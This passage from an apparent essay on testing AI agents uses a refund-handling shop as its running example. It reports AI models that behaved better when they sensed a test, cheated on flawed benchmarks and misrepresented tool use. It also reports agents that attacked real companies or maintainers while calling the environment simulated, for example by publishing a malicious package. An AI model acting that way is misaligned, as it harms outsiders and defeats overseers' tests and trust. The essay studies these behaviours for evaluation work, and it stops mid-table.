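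Anthropic also looked for evaluation awareness in the model's internal activity. In 43% of audit transcripts, an AI judge connected internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) cites the 43% figure in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, but objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection seems right, because a choice to double-check a calculation and a choice not to steal a password would both count towards the 43%.

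peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried to measure the effect. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but has stronger safeguards. peralice gave it a task that offered a tempting shortcut, with and without a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%.

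This was a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large. The model also rarely cheated in most of peralice's other trap environments, but did cheat on an ordinary benchmark task that happened to have exploitable flaws. These results are a reason to doubt that the fall from 39% to 3.1% is entirely a real improvement. Some of it may be, but the published figures don't show how much.

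### Mistaking the real world for a simulation

Anthropic's September 2026 investigation looked in most detail at the reverse error, in which an agent mistakes a real environment for a simulated one. It focused mainly on a run in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI while repeatedly writing that the internet was simulated.

Anthropic first showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the run, without the history, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged that 79% of the results pointed to a real system. During the run, the model had clearly reached that conclusion for about 1% of its actions. For the rest, it had described the results as part of the simulation (72%) or had not addressed whether the system was real (27%).

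The comparison is a little unfair, because the copies had to answer a question that the original model could ignore. But the original model had many chances to raise the question, and when it took a position, it almost always chose the one that let it continue.

Next, Anthropic paused the old transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to uploading the package, it said yes about 88% of the time. This had dropped to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the package went online, even though the model had seen more evidence of the real internet by then. When the model admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

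The third step was resampling, in which Anthropic reran parts of three incidents with edited evidence.

| Model | What Anthropic added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to the upload | Signs that the system was real | It wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from 11%, but still acted outside the sandbox in about 45%, as before |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating that the host was live on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so |
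| Internal research model, on seeing a real company's name | A sentence in its own reasoning saying that the situation was real | It backed off in 100% of reruns, against 14% with a neutral sentence and 0% with one saying that the internet was simulated |
| Opus 4.7, on finding a real company | A registration record showing an established business | It acted against the company in about 67% of reruns, against 69% without the record |
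| Opus 4.7 | A banner saying that access was not permitted | About 23%, nearly all of them only reading data |
| Opus 4.7 | An operator's note prohibiting access | 0% |

Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, so more proof made no difference. The Mythos 5 result is more worrying because an agent that is 88% likely to mention a danger but then proceeds anyway would give the shop little reassurance.

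Anthropic also found that a correction can lose much of its effect within a few turns. It reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped immediately in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns after the reminder. For the shop's agent, this supports enforcing the refund limit in the refund tool as well as stating it at the start of a long ticket.

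These reruns are limited evidence because they start after the model has begun to misbehave, and some of its later behaviour may just continue that pattern. The longer reruns also relied on another Claude model to simulate the tool results.

### The same experiment on AISI's incident

Järviniemi and colleagues used a similar method on the run in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's open-source project. On long tasks, the harness periodically replaces the history with a summary so that the model doesn't run out of space. The researchers edited this summary to include as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise.

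After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet when the researchers let it continue the task, it went on with the attack in all 25 runs, even with all 16 edits. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Five other models also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. But the gap depended partly on what the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

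Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was fake. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file in the project with instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have such files. In 12%, it argued that the date, 2026, showed that the environment was synthetic. The researchers found clearly invalid arguments only for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Random mistakes would sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion, so this looks like motivated reasoning, in which the goal of finishing the task influences what the model concludes.

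Training may have contributed, because many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, where "this isn't real" is usually a correct guess. Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the situation wasn't real, mostly in computer-use tasks whose intended solution was unavailable. The rate fell during training, so Anthropic doesn't consider training a confirmed cause.

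### Why the replications are hard to interpret

Because resampling starts from one bad run, Anthropic built new hacking exercises to measure how common the behaviour was. They ran on a simulated internet and could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Across 150 runs, Anthropic counted how often a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious code or deceiving a person. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

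Anthropic is cautious about these numbers, mainly because a model that attacks a target it has correctly identified as fake might not attack a real one. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had written that at least part of its surroundings was fake, which was true because the runs were simulated. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its runs of this kind. In the other 24%, it accepted the infrastructure as real but took the people for bots or actors.

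The rates may also be too high because the AI model running the exercise tried to provoke misbehaviour. And Anthropic doesn't know how often an agent in ordinary use faces an impossible task where it's unclear what it is allowed to do.

AISI's results show how much the set-up matters. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Anthropic's figures for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were over 30%, partly because it counted a wider range of actions, including faking an identity. Both organisations found Mythos 5 the worst, so that conclusion is fairly safe, but neither set of rates is a forecast for real use.

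GPT-6 Astra's 32% is especially hard to interpret because the model stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. The newer Claude models attacked much less than Mythos 5 but suspected an alignment test much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't confidently attribute the decrease to better alignment.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend against disregarding an attack because the agent wrote that it was in a simulation, since models also write this in real settings. They cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for such statements in the company's internal use of its models. At that rate, an agent handling 100 refund tickets a day for a shop would write that it was in a simulation about five times a week. OpenAI's traffic is mostly unlike refund tickets, but an agent's belief that it is in a simulation is clearly a poor safeguard against real attacks.

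### Weighing the remedies

Making tests more realistic can make them harder to recognise. When AISI ran real deployment tasks through its improved test software, the models couldn't reliably distinguish them from the original deployment, which shows that the software itself no longer revealed the test. An invented scenario can still reveal it. In another AISI study, all the models could reliably tell the test scenarios from deployment data when asked.

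Making tests realistic also has a drawback, because an agent that can't tell them from real work may mistake real work for a test. This is harmless if the agent behaves well in both, but dangerous if it acts as though anything is allowed in a simulation.

Building tests from real usage removes many of the clues that a test is artificial. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* starts from actual conversations for this reason, and the shop's shadow runs can similarly supply real tickets. But ordinary tickets seldom contain the temptations a tester most wants to study, and adding one by hand may make the agent suspect a test again.

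Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train and evaluate them*, suggests removing details of specific tests and oversight methods from models' training text. This might make tests harder to recognise, but Cam acknowledges that the case so far rests mostly on intuition and conceptual arguments. Removing the details also can't stop a capable model from working out that a scenario is odd.

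The most promising remedy is to train models to behave the same way whether or not a setting is real, since this addresses both errors. Anthropic uses training tasks that are impossible for a legitimate reason and rewards the model only for accepting failure. It had early versions of these tasks when it trained Mythos 5, but left them out of the final model's training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazier and employees found the version trained without them more usable. Anthropic now thinks leaving them out was a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more such tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

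That comparison used 12 simulated scenarios, so it can't rule out that the extra training also made the model better at recognising tests. A developer can check whether an agent behaves differently when it recognises a test by varying the clues that it is in one. The shop could run 200 tickets with realistic customers and the same 200 with obviously invented ones. Suppose the agent broke a rule on 12 of the realistic tickets (6%) and three of the invented ones (1.5%). If the clues made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 30, so the shop should base its decision on the 6% rate. If the two rates matched, the agent might be consistent, or it might have recognised both sets as tests, so the developer should also ask a fresh copy of the model which of the realistic tickets look invented, and why.

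## How well do sandbox results predict real deployments?

Even an agent that never suspects it is being tested may behave differently in real use, because real customers and services differ from the simulated ones in a sandbox. How much this matters depends on whether the developer wants to predict the agent's ability to do the task, its reliability, or its risk of causing rare but serious harm.

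A sandbox is well suited to testing ability. If the refund agent resolves a difficult ticket with the tools it will have in the shop, the developer knows it is capable of doing so. The developer learns less from a failure, because the same model might have succeeded with better instructions or a better harness. Measuring reliability takes many runs on a realistic mix of tickets. Detecting rare harm takes the most runs, and the situation that triggers it may never occur in the sandbox.

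### What a given number of runs can show

The following calculations assume that the runs are independent and that they come from the same conditions as the real work.

Suppose the agent handles 90% of tickets correctly. Its chance of getting eight in a row right is 0.9^8, or about 43%. For a 90% chance of doing so, it would need to get 98.7% of tickets right. Even at 99%, a shop with 100 tickets a day would get through only 37% of days without an error.

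An average success rate of 90% can also describe two different kinds of agent. An erratic agent has a 10% chance of failing on any attempt at any ticket. A predictable agent always fails on one kind of ticket, which makes up a tenth of the total, and never fails on the rest. If a tester picks a ticket at random and runs it eight times, the erratic agent has a 43% chance of succeeding every time, and the predictable one has a 90% chance. Repeating each ticket a few times can show which kind of agent the shop has, which is useful because the shop can send the tickets that a predictable agent fails to a clerk.

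When harm is rare, testers usually ask which rates of harm they can rule out after seeing none. If an agent causes harm in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound of approximately 3/*n* on the rate of harm.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound | Failures this allows in 100,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
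| 10 | 26% | 26,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. But after 300 clean runs, the shop can't rule out a rate just under 1%, which would mean almost 1,000 failures in 100,000 tasks. At $1 per run, the runs in the last row would cost $300,000.

The bound is also weaker for particular situations. The shop's 400 test tickets include 40 stalled payments and 20 hostile tickets, which involve a fraudster or hidden instructions. If all 400 runs are clean, the upper bound is 0.75% for the whole set, but about 7% for stalled payments and 14% for hostile tickets. If one real payment in 100 stalls, 100,000 tickets will include 1,000 stalled payments, and the agent could mishandle about 70 of them. The shop can check its logs to see how often payments stall. The logs are less useful for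 predicting fraud, because fraudsters will adapt to the agent.

Small pilots can easily miss a fairly common problem. In the UK institute's tests, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. At that rate, a ten-run pilot would have about a 43% chance of showing no unsanctioned actions. The combined rate is a poor guide to individual models, though, because that chance would be about 10% with Mythos 5 (9 of 43 runs) and 75% with GPT-5.6 Sol (1 of 35).

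The institute's runs weren't independent, and the shop's might not be either if it generates 300 tickets from ten templates. If the agent treats every ticket from a template the same way, 300 clean runs provide little more information than ten.

### What changes after the test

None of these formulas accounts for differences between the sandbox and the shop. There are at least seven reasons a sandbox result might not hold in the shop, and they affect the three predictions differently.

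| What changes | Example in the shop | Prediction most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Customers send blurred photos and complain about two orders at once | Reliability |
| Tools | The real payment service returns an error that the mock never produced | Ability and reliability |
| Users | Customers learn which complaints earn a refund | Reliability and rare harm |
| Permissions | The refund ceiling rises from $100 to $1,000 | Rare harm |
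| Duration | The agent works from records that contain its own earlier mistakes | Reliability |
| Scale | Fifty copies of the agent retry a stalled payment at once | Rare harm |
| Model version | The provider replaces the model | All three |

Singh and colleagues argue that a simulator alone can't establish real-world validity, and that testers also need to calibrate it, estimate its uncertainty and gather evidence that its results transfer.

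The same caution applies to METR's widely cited "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that progress looks much more modest if the model has to succeed 80% of the time. It also quotes METR's own list of five systematic differences between its tasks and real work. For example, software can score all of METR's tasks, and the agent doesn't interact with other agents, whereas a refund agent has to deal with customers who argue.

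### Code that passes the tests

Some of the best direct evidence comes from programming, where researchers can compare a benchmark's automatic tests with the judgement of the people who maintain the software. SWE-bench Verified, long a standard benchmark, contains 500 real bug fixes from twelve Python projects. An agent gets the project's code and a description of the problem, and passes if its changes satisfy tests it can't see. Epoch AI notes that the benchmark mainly measures simple bug fixing in well-known projects, and questions whether the results generalise to private code.

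METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined whether maintainers would accept code changes that pass SWE-bench's tests. Four active maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. Most of these changes had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They didn't know which changes came from an AI.

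The maintainers approved only 68% of the human changes, so their decisions were clearly noisy. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%. Even after this, approval rates averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic test scores, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes were only untidy, but others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the problem.

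The agents had one attempt each, while human programmers usually get comments and revise their work, so the agents might have done better with feedback. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old. The comparison therefore shows that passing the tests was a poor substitute for approval, but it doesn't show how large the gap is for current models.

METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) offers only weak evidence that a smaller share of passing changes was ready to use than in the later study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of its attempts at 18 tasks from two large projects, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its changes and judged that none was ready to use, but only four of the 15 had passed the tests. If half of all passing changes were ready to use, a sample of four would still contain none about 6% of the time.

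The four changes were also fairly close to finished. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the time the original tasks had taken. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and the automatic scoring didn't check for these.

Automatic tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently. In 59.4% of them, flaws in the tests or descriptions made the problem extremely difficult or impossible. Some tests required a specific function name that the description never mentioned. The audit covered only problems that models often failed, so this percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but the flawed problems still make up at least 16% of its 500.

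OpenAI also found that every frontier model it probed could reproduce details of some SWE-bench Verified problems or solutions, so the models must have seen them in training. Flawed tests lowered scores while leaked answers raised them, and the two effects were hard to separate. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI withdrew its advice to use the newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, after estimating that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too. Pass rates on it had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can contribute at most 70 percentage points, so at least ten points of the top score came from broken tasks. Some broken tasks had tests so incomplete that an unfinished fix could pass.

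Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built FrontierCode to score what maintainers want in a code change. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report that maintainers wrote the tasks and grading criteria for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. Tests and AI graders then apply the criteria, and a change scores zero if it fails any that the maintainer considers essential. In one example, Claude Opus 4.8 made a program print its warnings correctly, but a later edit could easily break its code.

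Scores still depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on the full set of 150 tasks, but 13.4% on the hardest 50. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) then introduced larger tasks and stricter criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on the previous version and 45.5% on the new one, while SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9%, dropping from third to last among the six models compared. Since a model's results can differ this much between two careful programming tests, a company can't judge from either score alone how useful the model will be on the company's code. Grading by maintainers' criteria also isn't quite the same as having maintainers decide, since they don't review each finished change.

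An agent that writes acceptable code may still not save time. In early 2025, the best models could resolve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified problems, but METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. Newer models appear to speed developers up, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), but the size of the speedup has become harder to measure. Some developers kept tasks out of the trial because they expected AI to speed them up, and many now run agents on several tasks at once, which makes the time per task hard to interpret.

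### A simulated shop and a real one

The comparison is looser for business agents. In early 2025 Andon Labs, a company that tests agents, published Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500, finds suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,218 on average over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. But in its worst run the model lost money, finishing with $476.

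Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost, let employees talk it into discounts, and for a time told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

The difference in users probably explains much of this. Vending-Bench used a formula to calculate sales from prices and other conditions, so nobody could haggle with the agent. The office shop's customers could message the agent all day, and some enjoyed testing its limits. A simulation in which no customer tries to persuade the agent can't measure how well it resists persuasion, even if the prices and deliveries are realistic.

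The simulation did give some warning that agents can behave erratically over long periods. In one simulated run, an agent treated the $2 fee as a crime and tried to report it to the FBI. In the office, Claude briefly claimed to be a person who could deliver goods while wearing a blue blazer. The simulated profits were a poor guide to real profits, but the general warning that an agent could become confused about its situation seems to have applied in the office too.

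The comparison is limited because it involved different versions of Claude, different tools and only one real shop. A second phase of the office experiment went better, but Anthropic had changed both the models and the tools, so it's unclear from the improvement which differences had mattered most. To measure properly how well sandbox results carry over, researchers need to run the same agents in both the sandbox and the real deployment.

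### Running the same agents in both places

*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested several trained policies both on a real robot and in SIMPLER, which simulates the same tasks. These policies are programs that turn camera images into a robot's movements. The tasks included picking up a drink can and closing a drawer.

Researchers who built a simulation for testing robot policies concentrated on two differences from the real laboratory that seemed likely to mislead the policies, rather than trying to copy every detail. These were how the robot's arm responds to commands and what its camera sees. To make the camera's view more realistic, they placed images of the real background behind the simulated objects. Simulated and real success rates correlated strongly. The simulation also reflected how sensitive the policies were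 to changes such as different lighting.

Besides correlation, SIMPLER measures how serious the simulation's ranking mistakes are. For each pair of policies that the simulation puts in the wrong order, the researchers take the difference between their real success rates. They find the largest difference for each policy and average these over all policies. A simulation that swaps two nearly equal policies therefore gets a small penalty.

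The shop could use the same method to compare three versions of its refund agent. These numbers are invented.

| Version | Success in the sandbox | Success in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 85% |
| B | 93% | 88% |
| C | 80% | 70% |

The sandbox wrongly ranks version A above version B, but their scores in the shop differ by only three points. The largest ranking error is three points for A, three for B and zero for C, so the average penalty is two points. If the sandbox results for A and C were swapped, the penalty would rise to 17 points, because the sandbox would rank the worst version first.

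The sandbox in the table is therefore useful for choosing a version, but it overstates A's success rate by ten percentage points. If the shop needs to know whether A gets at least 90% of tickets right, the sandbox gives the wrong answer. Whether a sandbox is good enough depends on whether the tester needs a ranking of versions or an actual success rate.

SIMPLER's success may not extend to customer service because customers, unlike drink cans, may change their behaviour in response to a failure. A modest number of runs is also enough to measure how often a robot picks up a can, but not to measure the rate of an accident that happens once in 100,000 runs.

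### OpenAI's forecasts from real conversations

OpenAI has published the largest comparison of predicted and actual behavior for language models. In December 2025, three of its researchers, Williams, Raymond and Carroll, described evaluations built from production data (records of real use). In June 2026, the company published a fuller method called deployment simulation and checked the method's forecasts against what the models later did.

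*Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes how OpenAI forecasts a new model's behaviour before release. OpenAI takes real conversations with an existing model, removes identifying information, and cuts each one off after a message from the user. The new model writes the next reply, and an AI grader checks it for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as deceiving the user about a tool. The share of bad replies is the forecast. After release, OpenAI applies the same grader to real traffic.

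*Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* used about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series deployments. It compared predicted and observed rates in 60 cases, each a type of behaviour in one of three models. The correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000 messages, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7.

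The correlation is high, but it somewhat overstates the method's accuracy. Some behaviours are far more common than others, so a forecaster could get a high correlation just by knowing which ones are usually common. OpenAI therefore also compared its GPT-5.4 forecasts with the assumption that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Deployment simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but it wasn't better overall.

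Deployment simulation did better when a behaviour's real rate changed by at least 1.5 times, beating the simple assumption in 8 of 11 cases. Across the GPT-5 series, it predicted the direction of such changes 84% of the time. OpenAI's existing evaluations, which use prompts that have caused trouble before, covered only some of these behaviours. On the 13 changes where OpenAI could compare the two methods, deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12, and the existing evaluations did so for seven. Large changes matter most to developers, but nobody knows in advance which rates will change, so developers can't use the forecasts only where they work best.

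The worst GPT-5.4 forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later observed 35.2, about 21 times as many. A company that relied on this forecast and had set a limit of 10 per 100,000 would have released a model that exceeded the limit.

OpenAI registered its predictions before GPT-5.4 came out, then improved its simulation and revised them about six weeks later. Nobody on the team had looked at the real outcomes by then, which protects against fitting the forecasts to them. But a developer deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 wouldn't have had the revised numbers.

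### Finding out why a forecast failed

OpenAI also separated two causes of error: the simulated environment and outdated inputs. To test the environment, it ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from GPT-5.4's own deployment and compared the results with what the model had done there. Since the model and the conversations were the same, any systematic difference had to come mainly from the simulated environment. To test the effect of outdated inputs, OpenAI kept the environment fixed and compared GPT-5.4's replies to old and new conversations.

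Flaws in the simulated environment caused most of the largest prediction errors. OpenAI estimates that with a perfect environment, the worst prediction would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. This is encouraging because developers can fix a simulation, but they can't know in advance what users will ask.

Once the shop has some live records, it could run a similar test. It would run its current agent in the sandbox on last month's real tickets, with the names changed, and compare the error rate with last month's live rate. If the agent paid twice on 2% of stalled payments in live use but never does in the sandbox, the developer should look for a fault in the mock payment service before testing a new version.

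OpenAI found that the frequency of a behaviour often changed more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although updates to the models' instructions may explain part of this. A forecast that was accurate in the first month can therefore become inaccurate later, even with the same model, which is a good reason to base forecasts on recent conversations.

The simulated conversations were also hard to distinguish from real ones. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled about 5% of the simulated ones and about 5% of the real ones as tests, compared with nearly all of the traditional evaluations.

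### From chat to agents

Most of this evidence comes from ChatGPT conversations in which OpenAI regenerated only one reply. A chat transcript contains most of what the model needs to reply, but an agent's next step may depend on hundreds of earlier tool calls and on files or services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would recreate the risk the test is supposed to avoid.

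OpenAI addressed this by having another model simulate the tools, as in the ToolEmu study, but with far more information. The simulator had a record of the original run, a searchable database of past tool calls, a copy of the code as it was at the time, and read-only access to network services. OpenAI tried this on about 120,000 runs of coding agents used by its employees.

A second model then had to tell real runs from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the extra information, and 49.5% when the simulator had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When OpenAI reran GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.4's own tasks, the rates of misbehaviour were also similar to the real ones.

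This is good evidence that the simulation can reproduce the behaviour of a model already in use. Predicting a new agent's behaviour is harder, because the record of the original run is least helpful when the new agent does something different, such as trying a password the old one ignored. These are often the cases a safety test is meant to find.

Outside testers face a further problem because they rarely have private records. OpenAI repeated its chat forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. Forecasts based on the public data correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* calls this informative, which is fair for a first check, but the predictions would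 be wrong about one time in three.

### Which predictions have held up?

Sandbox results predict an agent's basic abilities in deployment fairly well when the tools and tasks are similar. The 2026 incidents, in which agents built to attack practice targets also broke into real companies, confirmed this. METR's comparisons show that sandbox results are less reliable when success on a task is taken to mean that people will accept the agent's work.

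There is decent evidence that sandbox results predict rankings and directions of change in two narrow areas, which are robot tasks that researchers copied closely and fairly common chatbot behaviours tested on real conversations. Sandbox results predict actual rates less reliably. If a shop expects ten misfiled tickets a month, being off by a factor of 1.5 may not matter. But if it expects one wrong refund a month, being off by a factor of 21 could mean 21 of them.

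Agents have been tested much less for reliability over weeks of unsupervised work. The simulated and real vending businesses are a useful example, but not a controlled comparison. There also seems to be little published evidence comparing the same agent's mistakes with and without human approval, first in a sandbox and then in real service. That evidence would help the shop most, because it is considering removing approvals.

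Hardly any direct evidence supports predictions of very rare harm. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, the shop would see a behaviour about once every five and a half years, assuming 100 tickets a day and one message per ticket. A service that handles 100 million messages a day would see it 500 times a day. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including it.

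Testers can make rare situations more common in the sandbox and then correct for their real frequency, as in the stalled-payment example. OpenAI proposes something similar for future versions of its method. But this approach can't estimate how often cases like an agent finding an unknown flaw in a package server will occur, because nobody knows how often that opportunity will arise or what the next agent will do with it.

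## What evidence should justify each increase in autonomy?

The shop can't rule out every rare harm, but it still has to decide whether the clerk should keep approving each refund. Anthropic's usage data suggest that people often settle this by habit. Experience is some evidence, but a month without problems may only mean that no payment stalled and no fraudster wrote in. The shop will decide better if it writes down beforehand what it wants to claim about the agent and how much evidence that claim needs.

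### The claim and the sandbox behind it

Singh and colleagues formally model a sandbox as *S* = (*U*, *E*, *B*, *C*, *M*, *I*, *A*, *R*).

| Symbol | Part | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| *U* | System under test | The model, its instructions and the harness |
| *E* | Model of the environment | Order software with invented customers, and the mock payment service |
| *B* | Boundary | The network rules around the containers and the harness |
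| *C* | Inputs and disturbances that the tester controls | The 400 tickets and the stalled payments |
| *M* | Measurement | The trace and the list of payments |
| *I* | Means of intervention | A block on tool calls, and a way to freeze the containers |
| *A* | Preserved evidence | Traces, versions and scores |
| *R* | Residual risk | Whatever the tests left out, such as a payment that the bank cancels an hour later |

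Developers are probably most tempted to leave *R* blank. Singh and colleagues fill it in for an imagined test of a warehouse robot. The test involves no people and covers only some combinations of delays, so *R* still includes contact with a person and the untested combinations. A gap in *A* can also weaken a good test. Without the gripper's calibration file, even a complete record of the robot's grip may not support a claim about safe contact. The shop would have the same problem if it kept all 400 traces but didn't record the model version.

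The claim that the agent showed property *P* in *S* under assumptions Λ supports deployment claim *D* only to the extent that Λ holds.

For this decision, *P* is that the agent, running without approvals on the 400 test tickets, never paid before checking identity, never paid twice and never used the planted password. *D* is that the shop will save more than it loses if the clerk reviews refunds of up to $100 to real customers the next morning instead of approving them beforehand.

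Λ stands for the six assumptions, from fidelity to governance. The table repeats what each assumption requires and adds invented grades that the shop might assign after each round of testing.

| Assumption | What has to be true | After the sandbox | After a shadow run | After a small live trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | The test resembles the shop where it matters to *D* | Moderate | Moderate | Strong |
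| Coverage | The tested situations include those in *D* | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Observability | The records would reveal a breach | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Containment | The agent's effects stayed within the limits of the test | Strong | Strong | Moderate |
| Transfer | The agent will do in service what it did in the test | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
| Governance | A named person judges the evidence before the decision | Strong | Strong | Strong |
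| **Most that *D* can claim** | | **Weak** | **Moderate** | **Moderate** |

The last row applies the weakest-link rule. If *e*₁ to *e*ₙ are the grades of all the evidence that *D* needs, then

support for *D* ≤ min(*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ)

Singh and colleagues measure fifteen finer dimensions, but the same rule applies. After the sandbox tests, the grade for transfer is weak because nobody has compared how the agent behaves with invented customers and with real ones. A shadow run would raise that grade.

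### Is the rule too strict?

The rule lets one weak grade outweigh five strong ones, but it's still lenient in one respect, because it ignores how the chances of failure add up across assumptions. Suppose each of the six assumptions has a 90% chance of holding. The rule caps the claim at 90%, but if the assumptions are independent, the chance that all six hold is 0.9^6, or about 53%. If no two assumptions can fail together, it's 40%. So a developer with six moderate grades may have less than moderate support for the claim.

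The rule is too strict if the shop requires evidence it could do without. If the developer can't find out what the real payment service does when it stalls, fidelity stays weak, and so does the claim. But the developer can make the refund tool refuse any second refund on the same order, whatever the agent requests. *D* then no longer depends on the agent's handling of stalls to prevent double payments. The shop only needs evidence that the block works, which is much easier to get because the block is a few lines of ordinary code.

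The shop can also narrow *D*. If the agent has met too few tickets about international orders, the clerk can keep approving those.

I expect most disputes to be about the grades, because assigning them still takes judgement. A developer under pressure could call transfer "moderate" after fifty tickets or leave it off the list. The shop can make this harder by defining each grade before the tests. For example, transfer could count as moderate once somebody has compared the agent's decisions with the clerk's on 2,000 real tickets. Someone who isn't responsible for the launch date should assign the grades. The shop also has to choose which grade to require, and moderate might be enough for $100 refunds but not for $1,000 ones.

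### What is the clerk's approval worth?

How good the agent has to be depends on how many wrong refunds the clerk catches when approving its proposals. The shop can measure this by mixing some deliberately wrong refunds into the proposals and counting how many the clerk rejects. The figures below are invented.

Suppose the clerk rejects 60% of the wrong refunds. Approving 100 tickets a day takes a minute each, which costs $50 at $30 an hour. Reviewing 20 of them the next morning would cost $10, so the change saves $40 a day. In return, the shop loses the money that the clerk would have stopped. If a wrong refund costs $60 on average and the agent makes one on a fraction *e* of tickets, the extra loss per day is

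100 × *e* × 0.6 × $60 = $3,600*e*

The change therefore pays for itself if *e* is below 40/3,600, or about 1.1%.

If the clerk approves by reflex and rejects only 20%, the break-even rate rises to 3.3%. That increase doesn't justify accepting a worse agent. At 3.3%, the shop would lose $200 a day without approvals and $160 with them, so the approvals would barely help and the main problem would be the agent.

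This calculation suits ordinary mistakes but not fraud, because someone who finds a trick that works can repeat it and tell others. The shop needs stricter conditions for errors that people can exploit this way, and a limit on its total losses.

### From approval to review afterwards

The shop can now set the conditions for each step.

| Step | What the agent may do | Condition for going on | If the agent fails |
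|---|---|---|---|
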